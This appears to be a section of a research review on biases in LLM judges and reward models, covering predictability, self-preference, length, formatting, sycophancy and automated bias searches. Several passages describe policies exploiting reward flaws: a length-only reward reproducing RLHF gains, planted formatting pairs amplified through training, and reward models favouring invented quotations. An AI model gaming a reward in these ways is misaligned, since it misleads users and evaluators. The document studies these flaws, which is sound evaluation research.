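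To measure how much of the difference survives preference training, the researchers trained new reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same preference data with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap in how the two ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap largely disappeared only at around 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen, a third family, leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one and still differed from the other two with that much data.

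More data may not be enough if the training method preserves what the language model had already learned. The two reward models that favoured "love" and "freedom" are of a type designed to preserve the ability to generate text, and models of this type still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in policies. When models traded off competing values, the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or alignment method.

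The controlled training makes leakage a much more plausible explanation for the frequency effect, because it shows that reward models can keep preferences that did not come from their preference data. But comparing Gemma with Llama cannot reveal a preference for common words that both models share, and they may well share one because both learned from ordinary text in which the same words are common. A more direct test would measure the slope for frequency at successive points in reward-model training, with sentiment held fixed. If the effect comes from pretraining, the slope should be present at the start and shrink as the model learns from preference data. Christian and colleagues have published the intermediate versions of their reward models, so other researchers could run this test without training new ones.

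## Judges and text that is easy to predict

Evaluators may reward familiar phrasing across a whole answer as well as common words. Researchers measure this familiarity by how well a language model predicts the text. Early studies found that judges favour predictable text more than people do, which might also explain why some judges favour their own writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) then followed two families of models through training and found that the models' writing became more predictable but their preferences as judges hardly changed.

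### Measuring predictability

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a prompt x and an answer y of N tokens, predictability is the average log-probability of the tokens that actually came next:

predictability = (1/N) × Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The average surprise per token is the average log probability with its sign reversed, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average surprise in nats. If a model gives every token a probability of 50%, the surprise is 0.69 nats and the perplexity is 2. At 25%, they are 1.39 and 4. Both values depend on which model reads the text, and models usually predict their own writing better than writing by others.

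When a model measures how predictable a text is, the prompt has to come before the text. Without it, nothing indicates what the text will be about, so the opening tokens are very hard to predict. If this adds 10 nats in total, it adds 0.05 nats per token to a 200-token text but 2 nats per token to a 5-token text, so short texts look unpredictable merely because they are short. Nik Khah and Bahreini left out the prompt at first. One of their models wrote a story consisting of the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 500 for each token. They then put the writing prompt in front of every story and averaged over the story's tokens only.

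### Judges compared with human raters

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, compared judges' scores with human scores on two tasks, describing structured data in a sentence and correcting a sentence's grammar. Human raters had already scored 2,846 outputs for the first task and 4,221 for the second. The researchers put both sets of scores on a common scale and subtracted the human score from the judge's. Likelihood bias is the correlation between this difference and the log-probability of the output, so it is positive when a judge overrates likely text.

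On the data task, the bias was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama-2-13B. On grammar, it was 0.43 and 0.21. Both judges showed more bias when rating relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than fluency (0.26 and 0.20). People also consider predictability to some extent when they rate fluency, since natural sentences tend to be predictable. Relevance depends on the data the sentence is supposed to describe, so predictability is a poorer guide to it.

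The published formula uses the log-probability of the whole output, without dividing by its length. Every extra token lowers that total, so short outputs count as more likely. A judge that scored short sentences more generously than people did would therefore appear to have a likelihood bias. The measure also treats the human score as correct. In one example, people gave 85 out of 100 to "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", an unlikely sentence that garbles the name MotorSport Vision. The judge's lower score, 2.46 out of 5, seems defensible.

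Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, called a similar pattern "familiarity bias". They used SummEval, which has 16 expert-rated summaries of each of 100 news articles. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries that received each coherence rating, and of the articles they summarize. The perplexities come from an older OpenAI model because GPT-4's were not available.

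| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, rated by GPT-4 | Articles, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The perplexity of summaries falls steeply as GPT-4's ratings rise, but only slightly as the experts' ratings rise. Differences in severity could explain some of this contrast. A judge that rarely gives a 5 gives it only to extreme cases, whose average perplexity will also be more extreme, even if predictability affects the judge's ratings no more than the experts'. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles, although a predictable article doesn't make its summary more coherent. This may follow from the first pattern, because predictable articles probably produce predictable summaries.

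### Self-preference and familiar text

If judges favour predictable text and their own text is predictable to them, they will favour it even without recognising it as their own. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, first posted in 2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested this explanation on 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They measured self-preference as how much more often a judge agreed with people who preferred its answer than with people who preferred the other model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, a difference of 0.52, which was the highest among eight judges.

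In one of their examples, which also has thin context, a user wrote "Please list the blue items" without supplying any items. GPT-3.5 immediately listed blue things. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, and ended by asking for a category. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six judges whose perplexities they could calculate favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. When the perplexity gap was the same, it made little difference to those four whether they had written the answer themselves. Two weak models, Dolly and StableLM, did not fit the pattern.

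This supports the explanation, but the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with by far the largest self-preference. Also, one of the four judges, a model from the Open Assistant project, slightly underrated its own answers, even though it favored predictable text and its own text was more predictable to it than other models' text.

Newer work suggests that familiarity explains part of the preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. No judge evaluated its own answers, but some evaluated answers from another model in the same family. Judges supported those answers 3 to 8 percentage points more than other judges did. The answers were also much easier for them to predict, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families.

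When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%. They don't conclude that predictability causes 61% of the favouritism, because a third property could make a related judge both better at predicting an answer and more likely to choose it. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect, so differences in quality that people notice probably don't explain it.

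Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for self-preference among outputs of similar perplexity. They used programming problems, where automatic tests show whether the code works. Among the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge, judges wrongly passed a failed test 1.48 times as often for their own code as for code from unrelated models. The ratio was only 1.03 on medical conversations. A quarter is a wide range, so a judge's own code may still have been the most predictable code within it.

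Familiar wording also can't explain bias between identical texts. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges changed their scores for the same text when a label attributed it to them or to another model.

AI judges' general preference for model-written text may matter more than their preference for their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text was about 2 percentage points and not statistically significant. These results would fit a preference for predictable text if all five models found the same descriptions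 predictable, but the data include no measure of predictability.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer English answers to answers in other languages only because English is easier for them to predict. It found that predictability explains only part of the preference. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, preference and perplexity correlated at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge still leaned towards English when the perplexity gap was the same.

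### Two model families followed through training

All of those studies used fully trained models, so they could not show when in training the preference for predictable text arises. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspected that it comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. If that training makes models both write predictably and reward predictable writing, a judge trained this way would not give a model higher scores for learning to write more original stories.

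The researchers studied OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and then direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. OLMo-2 has one more stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers dropped 11 empty stories, leaving 1,389.

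Measured with the other family's base model, stories from OLMo-2's trained versions had 7% to 9% lower surprisal per token than stories from the OLMo-2 base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%. Nearly all of it came with supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the same versions as judges by showing them two stories and an unfinished sentence that would name the better response. They compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and averaged the results over both display orders. This method works even for base models, which can't reliably follow instructions. Each version judged 200 pairs of stories, all written by the other family.

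A model that can't judge stories still produces probabilities, so each version first had to pass a competence check. It compared 60 stories with copies that had their words shuffled, and had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time. When asked which story was better, all seven versions passed, with scores from 88% to 100%. But when one story fitted the prompt and the other answered a different prompt, they chose the fitting story only 50% to 70% of the time, so their verdicts depended mostly on the story alone.

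The main analysis estimated how the probability p of choosing story x over story y changes with surprise when length is held fixed:

p = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story. The table gives the estimates for the first and last versions in each family.

| Judge | b (surprise) | c (length) |
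|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | −0.057 | −0.069 |
| OLMo-2, final | −0.069 | −0.158 |
| Zephyr, base | +0.024 | +0.071 |
| Zephyr, final | +0.076 | +0.175 |

The stories in an average pair judged by OLMo-2 differed in predictability by 0.40 nats per token. This made the base model 2.3 percentage points (0.057 × 0.40) more likely to choose the more predictable story than if the two had been equally predictable. The effect rose to 2.8 points in the final version. For Zephyr, the estimates fell from the base model to the final version.

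Ten prompts leave a lot of uncertainty, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how large an increase in the preference for predictable stories they could have missed. With 95% confidence, training increased it by no more than 2.7 points on an average pair. On pairs with an unusually wide gap in surprise, the limit was about 5 points. They note that the method may understate the uncertainty with so few prompts. Even if the limit is accurate, OLMo-2's small initial preference could have doubled.

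Length mattered more after training. If one story is twice as long as the other, the estimates imply that Zephyr's base model favours the longer one by about 5 points and the final version by 12. OLMo-2's base model favours the shorter one by about 5 points and its final version by 11. Stories were cut off at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ended mid-sentence, which may explain OLMo-2's result. When asked which story was more creative, both model families increasingly favoured the longer one. The average difference between the probabilities in the two display orders also grew, from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr.

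The study can't establish whether these judges favor or disfavor predictable writing, because every pair compared stories from two stages of training and the later-stage story was usually more predictable. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the analysis, some of the estimates for OLMo-2 changed sign.

A clean test needs stories from one version of one model that are equally good but not equally predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with Zephyr and could not:

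- Asking for an improbable story did not make the stories less predictable.
- Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, added 0.77 nats of surprise per token but also produced a story that contradicted itself.
- Picking out ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable gave a gap of 0.18 nats, and two of the four that they checked had serious breaks in logic.

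The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six pairs. They ran no judges on these pairs because a judge with the same preference might be right rather than biased.

### Bias relative to people and change during training

The earlier findings and the checkpoint study are compatible, because a judge may prefer predictable text even if assistant training did not create that preference. It could plausibly come from pretraining. OLMo-2's base model already showed a slight preference for predictable stories, and it was the only one of the seven versions whose estimate for "better" differed clearly from zero. But Zephyr's base model showed no such preference, so it is too early to generalize about pretraining.

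The checkpoint study also lacks a human baseline. If people chose the more predictable story in these pairs 5 percentage points more often than the other, a judge with no preference would underrate predictable stories. The earlier studies have human ratings, but their texts differ in many ways besides predictability. If raters overlook a real merit that predictable texts tend to have, a judge that rewards it will appear biased.

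*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) includes a human baseline and more recent stories, 100 by people and 100 by models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge, an open model, rated the model-written stories higher on all 11 qualities tested, while people rated them significantly higher on only two, authenticity and elaboration. The judge also tended to give more predictable stories higher marks on every quality, and people tended to give them slightly higher marks on almost all. However, the judge gave every model-written story full marks for creativity, so it may have been responding to some trait of those stories other than predictability.

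The evidence shows that some judges rate predictable text higher than people do, but the evidence about the cause is much weaker. Assistant training added little to this preference in two families of small models judging very short stories, and results may differ for larger judges or other kinds of text. None of these experiments varied how much information judges got about the task, so they don't show whether predictability affects scores more when context is thin.

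### When the question is which story is "more creative"

Changing one word in the question revealed the clearest effect of training in the checkpoint study. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story to its scrambled copy.

| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, preference optimisation | 47% | 98% |
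| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, preference optimisation (final) | 40% | 98% |

Both base models passed with either word, but every trained version failed with "creative". Four of the five trained versions mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. The fifth, Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning, chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, which is the opposite of preferring predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", without requiring the text to make sense.

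The prompt's format does not explain the failure, because putting the question in the chat format each model had learned made little difference to the two versions tested. The original wording for "better" was ungrammatical ("The more better response is"), but both versions also passed when the grammar was correct. The failure may be limited to scrambled text, because the judges' choices between real stories varied and depended less on position, though it is unknown whether those choices were any good.

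A vague criterion can be a form of thin context. Researchers usually define creativity as novelty combined with value, but the question gave neither a definition nor a way to weigh the two, so a judge that counted only novelty could prefer the scrambled text. However, every judge passed with "better", which is at least as vague, and the base models passed with "creative" although they had no more context than the trained versions. Vagueness may have made the failure possible, but training changed how the models responded to the word "creative". The four versions that mostly answered "A" fell back on a surface default, the position of the text. Zephyr's fine-tuned version seems instead to have applied a learned meaning of the word, much as the judges tested by Alloula and colleagues did with "safe".

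Other judges' creativity ratings reflect different qualities from people's. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its ratings for elaboration and unrelated to those for surprise, whereas people's were closely related to novelty, originality, surprise and value. A definition might help, but only if it is clear. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reports that some definitions used in evaluation are so vague that human annotators aren't sure what they mean. It also reports that a judge's scores for one quality sometimes match human scores for a different quality more closely than human scores for the same one.

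Nik Khah and Bahreini did not test whether a definition would help the trained judges. An experimenter could show the judges the same scrambled pairs and ask which text is "more original while still making sense as a story". If the judges passed, the missing definition would be at least part of the problem. If they still failed, their trouble with the word would go beyond a lack of context.

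## Answer pairs that differ in length or style

Nik Khah and Bahreini could not produce stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Length, layout and tone are easier to vary, because a language model can change one of them and keep most of an answer's content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to build counterfactual pairs for five features, and compared evaluators' choices with those of people who read the same pairs.

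### Rewriting an answer twice

| Feature | Effect of the rewrite on an answer about the benefits of exercise |
|---|---|
| Length | Uses far more words for much the same benefits |
| Structure | Turns a sentence into a numbered list |
| Jargon | Replaces "blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis" |
| Sycophancy | Praises the user's question and agrees with its framing |
| Vagueness | Lists several general benefits without explaining any |

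GPT-4o first answered each question. It then rewrote the answer to add more of one feature, and rewrote the result to remove that feature. The evaluators compared the two rewrites and never saw the original. A rewriter makes changes that nobody requested, such as smoothing the grammar, and if only one version had been rewritten, an evaluator might prefer it for those changes. Because both versions were rewritten, most of those changes should cancel out.

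The pairs are still not perfectly matched. The longer answer about exercise also adds a few facts, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day. Vagueness changes the content by design, and the researchers' example of a vague answer also differs in structure because it is organized under short labels. Their published prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery, which is probably a copying error.

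The tests for length, structure and jargon used 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy test used 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on language processing.

### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair i, let m_i be 1 if the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let h_i be the same for the majority of three human raters. Over N pairs,

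skew = (1/N) × Σ m_i

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |m_i − h_i|

Skew is how often the evaluator chooses the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. Suppose that people prefer the longer version in 3 pairs out of 10:

| Evaluator | Chooses the longer version where people do (3 pairs) | Chooses the longer version where people don't (7 pairs) | Skew | Miscalibration |
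|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 60% | 30% |
| C | 0 | 3 | 30% | 60% |

Evaluator C chooses the longer version as often as people do, but not on the same pairs. Evaluator B chooses it 30 percentage points more often than people do, so it must disagree with them on at least 30% of pairs.

### What evaluators preferred

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and the judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Their preferences conflicted with the human majority in an average of 39.4% of pairs across the five features, and in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

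The skew toward structure is the highest of these but the least worrying, because people preferred the structured version about as often as the reward models did, and people and models disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The skew toward length is lower, but people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time.

The results for jargon show why the reward models' choices need to be compared with people's. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which looks neutral, but people chose it in only 20.9%. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would conflict in about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). The actual rate was slightly higher, so the reward models' choices did not indicate which jargon-filled answers people would choose.

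Judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

The human votes are a noisy standard for some features. On a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, agreement was 86% for vagueness but only 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. Three people voting at random would average 75%, or a little less if they could also declare ties. Raters leaned towards shorter answers overall but hardly agreed on which pairs were exceptions, so even an ideal evaluator would often disagree with the majority on length. The vagueness votes are more consistent, but they came from three of the researchers, who knew what the test was for.

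### Tracing the preferences to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to find where the reward models' preferences came from. An answer was preferred 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in its pair structured as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one with jargon. These rates correspond to bonuses of 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon under the Bradley-Terry formula.

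Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured how well the features predict choices between the rewritten answers. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12 over the five features), while a strong reward model was clearly more likely to (+0.36). They suggest that reward models turn small imbalances in the training data into much stronger preferences.

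This explanation doesn't fit every feature. Structure has the larger imbalance of the two, yet reward models and people agree best on it. The training labels' correlation with length was close to that of human choices on the rewritten pairs, where people tended to prefer the shorter version. The labels therefore don't obviously explain a preference for longer answers. All four reward models learned from the same collection, so the study can't compare models trained on more and less skewed data. Some of the preference may come from pretraining, as the preferences for agency and communion words did.

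### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. For each feature, they took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had it, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For two of the features, structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs.

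Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between the reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 ± 13.4 | −22.7 ± 13.3 |
| Jargon | −25.8 ± 13.3 | −17.0 ± 14.1 |
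| Length | −15.2 ± 14.5 | −3.4 ± 14.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 ± 14.9 | +3.8 ± 14.9 |
| Structure | −10.0 ± 10.2 | +4.7 ± 10.2 |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer version 15 points less often but agreed with people hardly any more. Like evaluator C in the example, they got closer to the right rate without getting much better at picking the right pairs, although the noisy votes may hide some of the gain.

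For structure and sycophancy, there was no excess preference to remove, and agreement may have got slightly worse. The added pairs probably contributed to any drop, because the feature always appears in the losing answer. A reward model can fit such pairs by penalising the feature, even where people like it. Adding the feature to some winning answers as well would make that penalty less useful for fitting the pairs.

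Training on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, lowered the skew for jargon to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%. The skew for length fell to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. Kim, Oh and Lee use the same technique for length alone in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, with pairs designed to separate content quality from wordiness.

### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

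Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested smaller changes. They collected answers with a given kind of formatting, removed that formatting, and had evaluators compare the two versions. For each kind of formatting, the table shows the percentage of 200 pairs in which each evaluator preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
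|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, a judge | 90 | 76 | 87 | 87 |
| Pairwise-model, which compares two answers directly | 97 | 94 | 71 | 85 |
| FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model | 96 | 69 | 15 | 65 |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98 | 51 | 55 | 27 |
| OffsetBias, a retrained version of FsfairX | 78 | 84 | 28 | 62 |

All five favour bold text, but their preferences for emojis and links differ. Training a model to reduce some biases can strengthen another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove several other biases, and its preference for lists is 84%, up from 69% in FsfairX.

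Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result and did not ask people to judge these pairs. That standard is doubtful for lists, since people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues preferred structured answers about nine times out of ten. Bold text can still reverse a close verdict. In one example, two answers both correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the second until bold type was added to the first, with no change in wording.

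A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list or bold text from a training set, then added pairs in which a formatted answer beats an unformatted copy of itself. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. At the same two shares, its preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 61% and then 88%. The training set had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500. So few pairs are probably enough because the two answers in each differ only in formatting, and because no other pair has a formatted answer that loses.

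The researchers then used a reward model with both planted preferences to train a policy that initially used bold text in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. One round of training on answers sampled at the start raised these figures to 4.2% and 45%. When the reward model instead scored fresh answers from the policy in each of three rounds, the figures reached 27% and 56%. Repeated rounds have a larger effect because the policy's new answers contain more bold text and lists for the reward model to favour.

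The planted pairs may not account for the whole increase. Other researchers had trained the same starting policy with similar settings and a reward model trained without planted pairs. Their policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, so ordinary preference data may be enough to produce the habit.

### A reward for length alone

An experiment from 2023 had already shown how far a single surface feature can take a policy. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything about an answer except its length:

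reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, for example 156 tokens. An answer of that length gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. The table shows how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's, according to simulated human raters built from OpenAI models. The last column is for a policy with no further training that generates eight answers and outputs the longest.

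| Task | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogue | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the gains from the learned reward models. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated raters may favour longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On general questions, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens but won less often than answers from the policy trained with the length-only reward, which averaged 118. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting policy discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on general questions and 51% on dialogue.

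Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the rise in learned reward models' scores during training came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On general questions, these within-group gains made up only 2% of the total increase, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. Within-group gains made up 27% of the increase for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

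In the preference data, the longer answer won just 56% to 63% of pairs. When the researchers balanced the dialogue data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between reward and length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the labels therefore doesn't always remove a length preference. These reward models were built on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the bias is in current ones.

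### Searching for unknown biases

All of these experiments test features that researchers already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose the features as well. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but makes a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefer the version without it. The search runs in a loop:

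1. Several language models of different sizes answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model compares the answers to each prompt and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. A rewriter adds each proposed feature to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. The reward model and the judge then evaluate both versions.
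3. The search drops the weakest candidates and keeps those with the best combination of high reward and low approval from the judge.
4. A language model proposes four variations of each survivor, and these go back to step 2.

After five rounds of testing, the researchers test the remaining candidates on new prompts with three rewriters. A result that holds for all three is less likely to be an artifact of one rewriter. The researchers then remove duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind.

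A search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, used invented prompts on 20 topics. It produced 17 candidates from seven topics, and 10 of them held up on a final set of prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search began with spelling mistakes, which lower the reward, and reached spacing through a series of variations. Triple spacing raised the average reward by 0.41, which gives a 60% chance of beating the same answer with normal spacing under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced answer only 3% of the time.

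The search also found a more serious bias. On questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured invented quotations from officials. In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues added other kinds of false but plausible details, which raised the reward by 2.52 on average. A gap of that size implies a 93% chance that the reward model prefers the answer with the false details, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. Like the judges that credited details missing from an image, the reward model seems to reward specific claims whether or not they are true.

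Some of these results may partly reflect length. In several of the published examples, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", so any added sentence makes it much longer. The judge's standard is also debatable in places. One of the 17 candidates is a suggestion that a distressed user speak to a mental health professional, which many people would welcome.

The search can also miss biases. When the researchers planted known preferences in a reward model, the first step found them most reliably if many of the sampled answers had the feature and many lacked it. It can therefore easily miss rare features, though the later variations can find some of them, such as triple spacing. A bias toward a rare feature may never affect a policy, because a policy that never writes triple spaces can't be rewarded for them.

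*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar search on judges. A larger model rewrites wrong answers to make them more attractive, studies the judge's mistakes and its explanations of them, and names possible biases. The search keeps every candidate bias that raises the judge's error rate on questions with a known answer, however slightly, so some may be due to chance. Across seven fairly small judges, the retained biases raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average. The increase was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, although the judges had initially made the fewest mistakes there. Surface features can evidently affect verdicts even when a question has a definite right answer.

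He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, set a stricter test for each proposed feature. Adding it to the lower-scoring answer must raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer must lower it. They used the results to train a model to propose better features. For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best version's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Because more than half of even the best version's proposals failed, a plausible description of what a reward model likes needs testing before anyone relies on it. They then add the proposed features that seem unrelated to quality to rejected answers to make counterfactual training pairs, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

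### Bias with the context held fixed

None of these studies varied how much the evaluators knew about the task. Bharadwaj and colleagues used single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, so both the human raters and the models had little context. A longer answer or more jargon may be better for some askers than for others, and the raters and models had to guess who was asking.

Wang and colleagues came closest to varying the context. Skywork-V2-8B favoured bold text but not lists across a broad mixture of prompts, and strongly favoured both on requests for how-to guides. But this compares different tasks, and a list is often the better format for instructions, so a reward model that favours lists more for these requests may be using the context well.

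The 60.1% skew for length is therefore evidence of a bias under thin context, but there is no matching figure for richer context. The skew could come from a constant bias or from one that grows as context thins. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding facts about the user to each question and having both the reward models and people judge the existing pairs again. People would need to vote again because the added facts can change which version is better, for instance by revealing that the reader is an expert. If the gap between the reward models' skew and people's stayed near 26 points, that would point to a constant bias, while a narrower gap would point to one that grows as context thins.

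Whether the bias grows as context thins also affects how to correct it. A reward model trained on counterfactual pairs learns a penalty suited to the prompts those pairs came from. If the bias does grow, a penalty learned from vague prompts may lead the model to mark down length that a user needs when the prompt describes that user well.

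## How a taste for typical text narrows a model's output

A preference in the training data can change the range of a model's answers as well as their style. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people who rate answers have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour conventional text even when it is no more useful than the alternative. They argue that training on such ratings contributes to mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving one or a few of the many answers it could give. In one of their examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same pun about a flat tyre every time.

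The proposal draws on the mere-exposure effect and evidence that people find text more believable when it is easy to process. The proposal is about human raters, unlike the earlier findings about AI judges.

### From a rater's taste to a narrower policy

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α × log π_base(y | x)

Here u is the answer's true usefulness, π_base(y | x) is the probability the base model gives to the whole answer, and α is the weight raters put on typicality. The full version has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer and cancels out.

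The formula for the best possible policy under the drift penalty β, used earlier to compare Gemma and Llama, applies here too. If the reference model is the base model, then

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Putting in the reward splits the last factor in two:

e^(r/β) = e^(u/β) × e^((α/β) × log π_base) = e^(u/β) × π_base^(α/β)

The base probability now appears twice, once with power 1 and once with power α/β. Adding the powers gives

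π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ × e^(u(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1 and only usefulness changes the probabilities. A positive α raises γ above 1, so likely answers gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. A smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty, strengthens this effect.

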